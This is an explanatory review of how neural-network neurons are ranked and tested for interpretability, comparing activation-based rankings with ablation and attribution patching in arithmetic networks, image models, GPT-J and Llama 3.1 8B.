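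The alternative is to correlate the description with activations on all inputs, which is expensive when people have to label them. The researchers estimate that testing one description of one neuron would cost about $600, with three raters per image. A small random sample may contain no examples of the concept, because most concepts are rare. In our example, 100 random pairs have an 82% chance of containing none of the 25 special ones, in which case the correlation is undefined.

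They use importance sampling, showing raters more of the images on which the neuron's activation is unusual and a cheap image model predicts that the concept is present. They then weight each image to correct for how likely it was to be sampled, so the estimate still applies to the full dataset. This needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling to reach a similar error. The raters' answers were wrong about 13% of the time, and a statistical method for combining them reduced the number of labels needed by another factor of five. The cost of the main study fell from a projected $108,000 to $720.

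The study compared popular explanation methods on two image models, and Linear Explanations, which Oikarinen and Weng proposed in 2024, performed best overall. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, and fits the weights to the neuron's full range of activations. This result is encouraging for sampling inputs below the highest activations, but the method also differs from its rivals in other ways, and two of its inventors took part in the comparison.

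In 2024, Oikarinen and Weng tested a method that explains a neuron's whole range of activations by predicting activations on 10,000 images they had not used for fitting. For the last block of ResNet-50, their best version reached an average correlation of 0.38, while three older methods that concentrate on top activations got between 0.09 and 0.19. They also replaced each neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured the damage to the network's loss, on a scale where 0 is no better than using the neuron's mean and 1 is perfect. Their best score was 0.07, and the older methods scored about 0.02 or less. Explaining the whole range helped considerably, but the descriptions still missed most of what the neurons contributed to the output. Ranking neurons by activation can likewise give a different order from ranking them by causal effect.

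Language-model research has adopted parts of these remedies. It commonly follows a 2023 procedure from OpenAI, in which one language model reads the text excerpts that most activate a neuron, writes a description, and then predicts activations on further excerpts. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) bases each description of a unit's activations on eight top contexts and tests it on four top and four random ones. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) bases its descriptions on up to five top samples and tests them on held-out positive examples and random negative ones. Both papers still derive their descriptions from top-activating inputs, although their tests include other inputs.

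Whether a few random inputs are enough depends on the neuron. About 63% of all pairs give our frequency-5 neuron a preactivation between −1 and 1, so random pairs cover the middle of its range well. But a unit in a sparse autoencoder is inactive on most text, so four random contexts will usually all give zero activation. That leaves moderate activations untested, and neuron 136 responded to dogs in that range.

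Some newer methods also change how they write the description. *Circuit Insights* (2025) surveys several, including one that samples from the top 1% of activations, sorts the texts into five groups by meaning, and describes each group separately. This can identify a neuron's unrelated roles if they all appear in the top 1%. Another method describes a unit using both the inputs that excite it and the outputs it promotes, which improves the descriptions, according to the survey.

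Later work also supports the advice to use several datasets. In *FADE* (2025), the dataset used to generate the descriptions lacked some concepts, such as line breaks, so the descriptions of units that respond to those concepts had gaps. Sampling that dataset more carefully could not have filled them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in automated explanation scores to choices in the pipeline, and notes that the choice of text corpus determines which units can be scored at all.

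The same study checks how stable descriptions are by drawing ten texts at random from a unit's top 100, writing a description, and repeating this five times. This is a useful test for outliers like the Snoop Dogg question, but it would not expose a mistake about the rest of the range. In our example, five draws of ten from the 25 pairs would all support the theory that the neuron detects special numbers.

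## Comparing the ranking with ablation

A complete plot of a neuron's values shows what the neuron responds to, but not whether the network's output depends on it. To find that out, a researcher has to change the neuron and see how the output changes. This is usually done by ablation, which means replacing the neuron's activation with zero or its mean and running the network again.

### Removing the top neurons and keeping only them

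Ablating the top n neurons of a ranking tests whether the network can do the task without them, and ablating all the other neurons in the layer tests whether the top n are enough on their own. Either result needs a comparison with random sets of n neurons, because a 5-point drop in accuracy is much stronger evidence for the ranking if random sets give a 0.1-point drop than if they give a 4-point drop.

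If removing the top ten neurons at frequency 12 does more damage than removing ten random neurons from the layer, the reason may just be that all ten have frequency 12. In that case, removing any ten neurons from the frequency-12 cluster would do as much damage. Drawing the random sets from that cluster tests whether its high-amplitude neurons matter more than the others. A layer-wide comparison is also too easy because it includes idle neurons. In the ordinary networks of *Grokking Can Be Steered*, a random ten would contain about three nearly unused neurons.

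One can also rank the neurons by how much damage ablating each one causes, then count how many of the top n also appear in the top n by preactivation. Two random lists of n neurons from a layer of N share n²/N neurons on average, which is about 0.8 for lists of 20 from a layer of 512.

Removing neurons and keeping them can make the same network look very different. *Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) describes simple systems in which three sources, which could be neurons, carry information about an answer.

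| How the sources determine the answer | Keep one source | Remove one source |
|---|---|---|
| Each is a copy of the answer | Enough | No loss |
| The answer is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 | Useless | Total loss |
| Only one of them carries the answer | Depends which | Depends which |
| Any two give the answer, but none does alone | Useless | No loss |

In an example of the last row, the answer y is 0, 1 or 2, r is a random number, and the sources are r, y + r and y + 2r, all modulo 3.

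A cluster in an addition network resembles the last row. Keeping only one neuron is useless because it raises the same candidate's logit the most on every input. Removing one does little harm. In a cluster of 116 neurons with equal amplitudes and evenly spaced phases, a single neuron can change a logit by at most 8% of the height of the cluster's signal on pairs with a = b. Someone who tested the neurons one at a time would find that none was necessary or sufficient, and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use that frequency.

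### Backup neurons

In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) suspect that this kind of redundancy explains some conflicting results in image classifiers. A unit is class-selective if it responds much more to one class of image than to the others. Morcos and colleagues (2018) ablated units one at a time, among other tests, and found no sign that selective units helped a network generalize. Amjad and colleagues (2018) got the same result with single units, but when they removed units cumulatively, selectivity seemed beneficial. Ablation can also do damage that doesn't show up in overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues (2018) found that removing a selective unit could lower accuracy on some classes and raise it on others, with little change overall.

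Ablation also can't show whether a network had to learn a property. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos penalized class selectivity during training. A ResNet20 classifier lost no accuracy when its selectivity was 2.5 times lower, and a ResNet18 on another dataset gained more than two percentage points. For arithmetic, we could similarly penalize frequency-5 waves. A network would probably learn to add with other frequencies, which would show that the task doesn't require frequency 5, but not whether an existing network uses it.

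The usual remedy for backup neurons is to remove components in growing groups. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, did this with attention heads in five language models. At each step they removed the head whose loss did the most additional damage, given the heads already gone. The resulting set shared only 3 to 5 heads with a list of 20 that they had built by testing heads individually, yet removing either set did about equal damage. So even two causal methods can identify different components as the most important.

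In an addition network with one hidden layer, there is a way round much of this problem. Instead of accuracy, which may stay at 100% until many neurons are gone, one can measure the height of the wave cos(w_k(a + b − c)) in the logits. Suppose a ReLU neuron's preactivation has amplitude A and phase φ, and its outgoing weights have amplitude B and phase ψ. Its contribution to that height is proportional to

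A · B · cos(ψ − 2φ).

The cosine measures how well the output phase matches double the input phase. A mismatch of 60° halves the neuron's contribution, and beyond 90° the neuron subtracts from its cluster's output. Because the logits are a sum over neurons, the other neurons don't change how much each one contributes.

According to the formula, a preactivation ranking, which uses only the amplitude A, should agree with a causal ranking if B increases with A and the phases match. Both conditions roughly hold in a balanced network with well-formed clusters, but the ranking can be wrong if either fails.

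### Zero or the mean

Zero and mean ablation can give different results for the same neurons. Let m be a neuron's mean activation and o(c) its outgoing weight for candidate c. Mean ablation leaves a contribution of m · o(c) to the logit for c, while zero ablation leaves none. For a set of neurons, the logit for c therefore differs between the two ablations by the sum of m · o(c) over the set, which is the same for every input.

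The neuron in our earlier example has preactivation 5 + cos(w₅s). Zeroing it removes both a wave of height 1 and a constant of 5. If the rest of the network has adjusted to the constant, removing the constant may hurt performance far more than removing the wave. Mean ablation removes only the wave, so it better tests whether the network needs that wave.

For a complete cluster with equal amplitudes and evenly spaced phases, the constants cancel and both methods give the same logits, but for an unbalanced top set the constants don't cancel. In the cluster of 50 neurons from earlier, the ten with the largest cosine parts all had similar output phases. Zeroing those ten neurons changes the same logits on every input, by up to 36% of the whole cluster's signal on pairs with a = b.

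Both replacements can also put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) avoids zeroing attention heads for this reason, and instead replaces a head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. This differs from using the head's own mean over many inputs.

The wrong intervention can make a good ranking look worthless. In M-BERT, Antverg and Belinkov could usually zero about 400 of the 768 entries in an early layer without changing the output. When errors did appear, the model mostly predicted common words or stray punctuation. In some cases, zeroing entries from the bottom of a ranking worked better than zeroing them from the top. When they shifted the entries instead, as in the Spanish gender example, every ranking beat both its reverse and a random order, and the reversed rankings had no effect on the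 output.

### Activation and causal rankings in larger models

Wang and colleagues compared several rankings in two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The tasks were answering questions about images, reading text in them, writing captions and matching images to text. The researchers selected neurons on 7,000 images, masked the top 1%, and measured the relative loss of performance on 3,000 other images.

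Their causal score intervenes on attention heads, not directly on the neurons.

1. Find the heads whose replacement hurts the task most.
2. Compute each neuron's contribution to the correct answer, which is its activation multiplied by the match between its outgoing weights and the answer's output vector.
3. Disrupt each important head in turn and record how far the neuron's contribution falls.
4. Average these falls, giving more weight to the more important heads.

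| How the top 1% was chosen | Average loss, LLaVA | Average loss, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.21% | 1.97% |
| Entropy of activation probability | 3.61% | 0.51% |
| Activation probability | 7.72% | 7.53% |
| Mean activation | 8.89% | 12.02% |
| Causal score | 18.38% | 21.91% |

Ablating the neurons picked by mean activation did six to seven times as much damage as ablating random ones, so mean activation is a useful guide. Ablating those picked by the causal score did about twice as much damage as that. Some of the published figures may be wrong, because the losses for reading text are identical in both models for all three activation statistics. Leaving that task out makes little difference. The averages become 6.7% and 10.9% for mean activation, and 18.2% and 22.2% for the causal score.

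Methods that look beyond activations do not always do better, and the value of the simple ranking evidently depends on the model. For question answering, Wang and colleagues also tested direct logit attribution, which uses a neuron's outgoing weights to estimate what it adds to the answer's logit. In LLaVA, ablating the neurons chosen this way caused a loss of 7.4%, compared with 6.8% for mean activation. In Qwen, the loss was 9.8%, compared with 22.1% for mean activation, which also slightly outdid a causal method that patches groups of neurons (20.1%).

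Kadir and colleagues compared two rankings of neurons in attention heads, using "neuron" to mean one output dimension of a head. The models had to copy a domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. For the causal ranking, the researchers set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. For the other, they used information gain, sorting each neuron's values into eight bins and calculating how much knowing the bin helps to tell a network question from an ordinary one. Like a preactivation score, information gain needs no intervention.

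They also trained a simple classifier on the top causal neuron's value and tested how well it recognized prompts that asked for network information. The table gives its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive prompt above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

| Model | Top neurons of the two rankings | AUC, top causal neuron | AUC, random neuron in the same head | AUC, top causal neuron on new data |
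|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Same neuron | 1.000 | 0.727 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same head | 0.665 | 0.633 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Same head | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Same head | 0.969 | 0.675 | 0.463 |

The rankings agreed on the top neuron in one model out of five. In Qwen3-8B, agreement on the head was automatic because only one head had survived the earlier screening. Comparing only the top-ranked neurons is a harsh test, since two neurons with nearly equal scores can easily swap places. Kadir and colleagues suggest that several neurons carry overlapping versions of the same signal, which would produce such close scores, but they did not check this by ablating neurons jointly.

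In Qwen3-8B, an AUC of 0.665 is little evidence of a real signal, because a random neuron from the same head gets 0.633. In Qwen3.5-4B, the neuron that both rankings put first was little better than guessing on records from another source, while the classifier that used whole heads still had an AUC of 1.000.

Neither study tests a Fourier ranking. Wang and colleagues averaged activations over images and text, and Kadir and colleagues studied dimensions that have no ReLU. Their results show that activation-based and causal selection can differ substantially, but we can't infer from them how large the difference is for Fourier features in an addition network.

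### Judging a ranking apart from its classifier

The AUC figures depend on both the neuron and the classifier. Antverg and Belinkov argue that researchers should separate the two, because a strong classifier can make a poor ranking look good. At the time, researchers commonly trained a classifier, used it to rank neurons, and then judged the ranking by how well the same classifier did with the top few.

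To separate them, Antverg and Belinkov took three ranking methods, reversed each one, and added a random order, which gave seven rankings. They tested every ranking with two classifiers, one linear and one that assumes each neuron's values follow a normal distribution. They did this for 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer.

In almost half of the combinations, the original rankings did better than the random order, and the random order did better than the reversed rankings, as hoped. In the rest, one classifier could do better with randomly ordered or reverse-ranked neurons than the other did with its own top-ranked ones. With ten neurons, the normal-distribution classifier was significantly more accurate on six of the seven rankings. A control task with random labels showed that part of this advantage came from the classifier memorizing which words had which labels,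 which is not evidence about the neurons.

The linear classifier also did better with small sets chosen by the other method than with small sets chosen by its own. Testing it only on its own sets would not have shown that its ranking was the weaker one for small sets.

A preactivation ranking needs no trained classifier, but the same problem can return when a researcher evaluates the ranking. Suppose the researcher fits a linear regression to predict cos(w_k(a + b)) from the activations of the top ten neurons. A good fit would show that the information is available in those neurons, but the fitted weights may be quite different from the outgoing weights that the network uses. The researcher would have to run the same regression on random sets of ten neurons from the cluster to learn whether the ranking helped, and intervene on the network to learn whether it uses the information.

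### Removing frequencies from arithmetic networks

Interventions on arithmetic networks have mostly removed frequencies, not selected neurons. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained one-layer transformers to do arithmetic modulo 113 in two artificial languages with no symbols in common. They trained 20 networks on each of five combinations of tasks, such as addition alone or addition with subtraction. Removing the selected Fourier directions lowered accuracy by at least 0.961 in every network, leaving less than 4% of answers correct.

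They did a further test with a particularly good control. For each language, they found the eight directions, out of 128, along which the network's average internal state varied most from one answer to another. They removed one language's directions while the network worked in the other language, keeping the mean state intact, which is a form of mean ablation. In the networks trained only on addition, this lowered accuracy at the final stage by 0.989. Removing directions taken from a different network that had learned the same task lowered it by 0.001. Removing random directions could have little effect simply because they have no structure, but directions from another successful network have the right kind of structure. The small drop therefore shows that the effect depends on the particular directions this network uses.

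Nanda and colleagues were also testing frequencies when they rebuilt activations from their network's five frequencies, since they kept every neuron and changed only its activation.

These experiments are strong evidence that the networks compute with the chosen waves, which is an assumption behind ranking neurons by frequency. But they can't show that the ten highest-ranked neurons matter more than the next ten, because removing a frequency affects every neuron in the cluster at once.

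### Removing neurons from arithmetic networks

*Grokking Can Be Steered* comes closer by deleting neurons from networks that add modulo 31, either at random or in order of the length of their outgoing weights, longest first. The score is the area under the curve of test accuracy against the fraction deleted, up to 80%, scaled so that 1 means no loss of accuracy. In ordinary networks, random deletion scored 0.674 and ranked deletion 0.332, so neurons with long outgoing weights matter more. In networks trained with equal learning signals for all neurons, where the lengths were almost equal, random deletion scored 0.770 and ranked deletion 0.581.

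They also looked for small sets of neurons that could perform the task alone, by pruning each network until test accuracy fell to 0.9. One method removed the neurons with the shortest outgoing weight vectors first. The other used a greedy search to find neurons that the network could work without.

| Neurons left out of 256 | Ordinary network | Equalized network |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned by outgoing length | about 97 | about 205 |
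| Pruned by greedy search | 65 | 96 |

In networks with 2,048 neurons, the gap was much larger. To keep 95% accuracy, the equalized networks needed 1,692 neurons on average when the researchers pruned by length, but only 138 to 229 when they used greedy search. Length is evidently a poor guide when all the neurons have nearly the same length. Ranking by preactivation amplitude would have the same problem in a network like that of He and colleagues, where the amplitudes were almost equal.

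Two studies have selected neurons by how periodic their weights are, which outgoing length does not measure. Swaroop zeroed the neurons without a clear frequency and found almost no change in accuracy. This supports discarding the neurons at the bottom of such a ranking, but gives little evidence about the order at the top.

Liu and Lu studied networks that had learned modular addition from data with many wrong labels, hoping to separate the neurons that had learned the rule from those that had memorized the errors. They ranked neurons by the inverse participation ratio of their outgoing weights, tried keeping only the top k for every possible k, and chose the k with the best accuracy on validation pairs. Then they tested the reduced network on unseen pairs.

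Keeping the most periodic neurons improved accuracy, especially when few labels were wrong. Ranking by neuron strength worked about equally well, and for multiplication it worked better, as expected from Nguyen's results.

Liu and Lu kept all the neurons and filtered their weights instead. For each neuron, they found the strongest frequency in the outgoing weights, kept that frequency in both the incoming and outgoing weights, and deleted the rest. This worked far better than selecting neurons. Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the filtered network got nearly all the test pairs right. A network built from only the deleted frequencies mostly reproduced the memorized errors.

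Selecting neurons first and then filtering them did not work as well as filtering the whole network. The discarded neurons must therefore have contained useful waves, mixed with what remained of the memorized labels. Low-ranked neurons had waves that were hard to see among other frequencies, but the network's ability to add still depended partly on such neurons.

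## Selecting Fourier neurons in GPT-J and Llama

In the small networks, a researcher could rank the neurons in one hidden layer using every possible input. A pretrained language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and only a small fraction matter for arithmetic. Two studies of such models therefore worked in the opposite order, first selecting neurons by their effect on the answer or the direction of their output, and then finding that these neurons follow waves.

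### Attribution patching in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, on all 10,000 problems a + b with both numbers between 0 and 99. It got 80.5% right. Because this addition has no modulus, a wave is easier to describe by its period T, the number of steps after which it repeats. On a range of p numbers, a wave of frequency k has period p/k. GPT-J represents each number with waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, plus a straight line along which the numbers increase.

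GPT-J has 28 layers of 16,384 neurons, or 458,752 neurons. The direct way to measure a neuron's effect is activation patching. For example, a researcher runs the model on 23 + 45 and stores the neuron's activation, then runs the model on 61 + 45 with the stored activation in place of the neuron's own and records how much the logit for 68, the answer to 23 + 45, rises. Each neuron needs a separate run, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that patching every neuron would take too much compute.

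They used attribution patching instead, which estimates all the effects at once:

score = (activation on the original problem − activation on the altered one) × gradient.

The gradient is the rate at which the chosen logit changes with the neuron's activation. One backward pass, the calculation used in training, gives every neuron's gradient. If a neuron's activation is 0.9 on the original problem and 0.2 on the altered one, and its gradient is 2, then its score is (0.9 − 0.2) × 2 = 1.4. According to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), a neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the two inputs and the output is sensitive to that response.

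A preactivation ranking measures only how strongly a neuron responds. In attribution patching, a neuron with a large wave but no influence on the logits has a gradient of zero, so it scores zero. Rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change its score, because the factor that enlarges its activation shrinks its gradient. The score does depend on the choice of problems. For example, a pure period-10 neuron has the same activation on 23 + 45 and 33 + 45, so it scores zero on that pair. Averaging over many pairs avoids this problem.

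The estimate assumes that the model's output changes linearly between the two activations. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) classifies it as a first-order Taylor approximation, equivalent to an older method called input times gradient. The estimate can fail when the output is nonlinear. Suppose a neuron has activation v, and a later ReLU outputs max(0, v − 1). At v = 0.5 the gradient is zero, so the neuron scores zero, but raising v to 3 would raise the ReLU's output from 0 to 2.

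*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss important components, though attribution patching still clearly outperformed the other fast methods compared. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) predicts that attribution patching's error is largest where the output's curvature dominates, so the method can be accurate for one model and task and poor for another.

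### Fitting waves to the selected neurons

Kantamneni and Tegmark kept the 4,587 highest-scoring neurons, 1% of the total, and replaced the activations of all the others with their means. GPT-J still answered 80% of prompts correctly. Their patching experiments used only problems that the intact model gets right, so the 80% is probably a share of those problems. Because they actually ablated the neurons, errors in the gradient estimate can't have inflated the result, though they may have caused the researchers to miss some useful neurons.

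The cut-off depends on the measure of success. When the researchers measured the correct answer's logit instead of accuracy, ablating some neurons seemed to help on average, although it didn't produce more correct answers. They suspect ablation raised the logit a lot on some prompts and hardly at all on others, so they based the cut-off on accuracy.

Only then did they describe the neurons with waves. They fitted each selected neuron's preactivation with the formula

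N(a, b) = Σₜ [cₜ t + Σ_T c_{T,t} cos(2π(t − d_{T,t})/T)],

where t stands in turn for a, b and a + b, and T for 2, 5, 10 and 100. This gives three straight-line terms and twelve waves. Each line has a slope and each wave has a height and a shift, so 27 numbers stand in for a neuron's 10,000 preactivations.

The researchers then replaced the real preactivations with the fitted ones, again holding all other neurons at their means. This gave roughly 75% of the performance of the real preactivations, so the waves and lines capture most of what these neurons contribute but leave a substantial part unexplained. Neurons with larger effects tended to fit the formula better.

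In the fits, the selected neurons in layers 14 to 18 mostly follow waves in a and waves in b, which they use to construct waves in a + b. From layer 19 onwards, the selected neurons mostly follow waves in a + b and write the answer to the logits. A ranking that counted only waves in a + b would therefore favour the later neurons and tend to miss the ones that do the adding. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the exact calculation that turns waves in a and b into waves in a + b.

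A ranking at period 100 could also select neurons that only track size. If a neuron's preactivation is a + b, about 61% of its variance on the numbers from 0 to 99 falls at period 100, because a single slow wave is the closest the Fourier basis comes to a steady rise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted lines and waves together, which reduces the confusion but can't remove it entirely, since a line and a slow sine wave overlap. They were cautious about long periods, and included 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

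The range of numbers analysed can also determine whether a wave appears. Period 2 stood out in GPT-J's internal representations of 360 numbers but not of 361, although later experiments showed that the model uses that period. The task sets the range in modular addition, but the researcher has to choose it in ordinary addition.

### Selecting by output direction in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary addition and on questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "what month is six months after August?" They selected neurons by output direction in three steps.

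1. **Find where the model stores the sum.** At each position in the text, Llama's internal state is a list of 4,096 numbers that each layer adds to. The researchers trained a small set of directions in this state so that copying the state's components along them from one prompt to another would make the model give the first prompt's answer. For addition, 16 directions just after layer 18 did this on 96.6% of test pairs. These directions span a subspace.
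2. **Score each neuron's output vector.** A neuron in layer 18 adds a fixed vector d to the state, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Its score is ω = ‖Rd‖/‖d‖, where R picks out the part of d in the subspace and ‖ ‖ means length.
3. **Keep the neurons with ω above 0.4.** This left 28 neurons for addition, about 0.2% of the layer. The researchers chose the threshold by eye from the distribution of scores.

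If d is (3, 4, 0) and the subspace is the first coordinate, the part of d inside the subspace has length 3 and the whole vector has length 5, so ω is 0.6. A random direction in Llama's state would have an ω of about √(16/4096), or 0.06, so the threshold of 0.4 is far above chance. However, at the threshold only 16% of d's squared length is inside the subspace, so most of the neuron's output can point elsewhere.

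ω measures almost the opposite of a preactivation score. It uses only the outgoing vector and ignores the size of that vector, so a neuron that never fires could score 1. The researchers therefore had to test the selection by ablation, which gave these accuracies:

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | Their signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 1 to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% |
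| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% |

The second column gives the results of zeroing every neuron in layer 18 except the selected 28, with all other layers intact. This lowers addition accuracy by only about 8 points, so removing 28 random neurons from the layer would probably do very little. The drop to 24% when the selected neurons are removed is therefore strong evidence that they matter.

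Feucht and colleagues warn that their set probably lacks some neurons with large periods. When they kept only the 28 neurons, most of the new errors were on problems with two large numbers, where large periods should help most. The threshold may have excluded those neurons.

After selecting the 28 neurons, the researchers averaged each one's activation over all problems with the same sum. The neurons fell into six groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group wrote to directions with its own period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes the result as several small sums computed in parallel. For 6 + 8, the model finds 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10, and later layers combine these into an answer. The researchers could change the model's answers by altering the waves directly, but only by scaling them to ten times their natural size, so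 Goodfire calls the account compelling but incomplete.

### Neurons with two preactivations

Llama's neurons are gated, so the term "preactivation ranking" is ambiguous for them. Each neuron has two incoming weight vectors, g and u, and its activation is

SiLU(g·h) × (u·h),

where h is the state entering the layer and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Only the gate value g·h enters the nonlinearity, which makes it the preactivation in the usual sense. The other value, u·h, has just as much influence on the result.

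In the hours task, neuron 8887 has a large gate value when the starting hour is a multiple of five. Its other value is large when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. By the researchers' criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs this way for hours. For ordinary addition, all 28 use both vectors to read both numbers.

A gated neuron's output can include a wave in a + b that is absent from both of its preactivations. For example, if we ignore the SiLU, multiplying a gate preactivation of cos(2πa/5) by a second preactivation of cos(2πb/5) gives waves of equal amplitude in a + b and a − b. Ranking neurons by the a + b wave in either preactivation would give this neuron a score of zero, but ranking them by the same wave in the product would find it. One option is to rank neurons by each preactivation and by the product separately.

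Causal scores need a rule for gated neurons too. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply a version of attribution patching to Llama's neurons, using the activation after the multiplication. They halve the gradient at each multiplication when tracing credit further back. Without the halving, the credit for a product xy would total 2xy, because x times its gradient and y times its gradient each equal xy. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons chosen by this method were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly.

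Gating also makes rescaling a bigger problem, because u can be multiplied by a negative factor. Flipping the signs of both u and the output vector d doesn't change what the neuron adds to the rest of the network, but it makes every positive activation negative.

Neuron 10297 fires when one number is even and the other odd, and neuron 1712 responds when both are even. Their output vectors point in almost the same direction within the addition subspace, with a cosine similarity of 0.997, but neuron 1712's activation is always negative, so the two push the state in opposite directions. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed just these two neurons, probability shifted from the correct answer to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

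Ranking by highest activation would place neuron 1712 below every neuron whose activation is ever positive. If the signs of u and d were both reversed, the neuron would have the same effect but rank above every neuron whose activation is never positive. Ranking by amplitude avoids this problem because flipping a wave's sign doesn't change its amplitude. The ranking would still have to use the right preactivation, since neuron 1712's gate value alternates clearly with the inputs, while its other value stays mostly negative and varies only a little.

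### Periods for months and weekdays

Feucht and colleagues found that layer 18 handles questions about months by adding the numbers in base 10, rather than using the obvious period of 12. It turns "six months after August" into 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's state from month questions into addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month.

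The directions that hold the answer overlap mainly with waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 for both months and weekdays. The researchers also included periods 20 and 50 when they altered the waves for month questions. A circle of months appears at the position where the model gives its answer, but only in layers 22 to 25.

A researcher who used only the 12 months as inputs could easily mistake one period for another. If a neuron follows a perfect wave of period 10 over 12 consecutive numbers, between 83% and 97% of its variance falls at period 12, depending on its phase. This would look like excellent evidence that the neuron represents months on a 12-month cycle. Testing the same neurons on ordinary addition is a good check, because period 10 fits exactly over the numbers from 1 to 100 and the mistake would be obvious.

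The researchers could make the most sense of the model's weekday sums by counting Monday as 5 instead of the more natural 1, and they can't fully explain why. This shift of four changes only a wave's phase, so it could distort a ranking based on a fixed cosine but not one based on amplitude.

### Choosing the inputs

Both studies ran every problem in a limited range, but nobody can list every text in which a language model might add numbers. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so a ranking based on two-digit numbers may not hold for three-digit ones. Wording also matters, since Llama's accuracy on month questions fell from 81% to 19% when the question was about the month a pregnant woman would give birth. A neuron also has a separate preactivation at each position in the text, and both studies looked at the last position, where the model produces its answer.

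Feucht and colleagues tested their 28 neurons on rephrased questions. Zeroing the neurons lowered accuracy on every rewording, for example from 95% to 50% on one version of the weekday question. A preactivation ranking would need a similar test, because a neuron might follow a wave in one template but not in another.

### A comparison that neither study made

Neither study ranks neurons by preactivation and compares the top-ranked neurons with the ones it selected. Their results show that neurons chosen for their effect or output direction tend to follow waves, but not that neurons with large waves tend to affect the answer. If a few thousand other neurons followed waves equally well without affecting the answer, a preactivation ranking would select mostly those.

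The comparison for GPT-J could run as follows.

1. Run the 10,000 problems and fit each neuron's preactivation at the last position with lines and waves of the four periods. Running totals for each neuron are enough, so there is no need to store billions of preactivations.
2. Rank all 458,752 neurons by the combined amplitude of their waves in a, b and a + b, and keep the top 4,587.
3. Set all the other neurons to their means and measure accuracy, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did for their own selection.
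4. Repeat with random sets that have the same number of neurons in each layer as the preactivation set.

Accuracy near 80% would show that the ranking is about as good as attribution patching for this task. The researcher should also count the neurons that the two selections share. Two random sets of this size would share about 46, so an overlap of several hundred would be far above chance, even though most of the neurons in each selection would still be different.

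For Llama, the same test would require ranking the layer 18 neurons separately by gate value, by the other preactivation and by the product of the two. For each ranking, the test would zero the top 28 neurons, then keep only those 28. The results could be compared with the 24% and 86% that Feucht and colleagues found.

Ranking neurons by preactivation could select ones that follow a wave closely but contribute little to the model's accuracy. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama further on month questions in which the month's number plus the offset (the number of months to add) was at most 24. Its accuracy on all questions with sums up to 96 rose from 36.3% to about 72%, and its base-10 waves became cleaner. But when they copied only the cleaner waves for the month and the offset into the original model, accuracy rose to just 37.3%. Copying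 the 16 most-changed directions instead recovered most of the improvement. The experiment tested directions, not individual neurons, but it is a reason to judge selected neurons by their effect on answers rather than by how closely they follow a wave.

Ranking neurons by preactivation might still find some that ω missed. A researcher could add the neurons with the largest amplitudes at periods 50 and 100 to the original 28, zero the rest of layer 18 again, and check whether accuracy recovers on problems with two large numbers.
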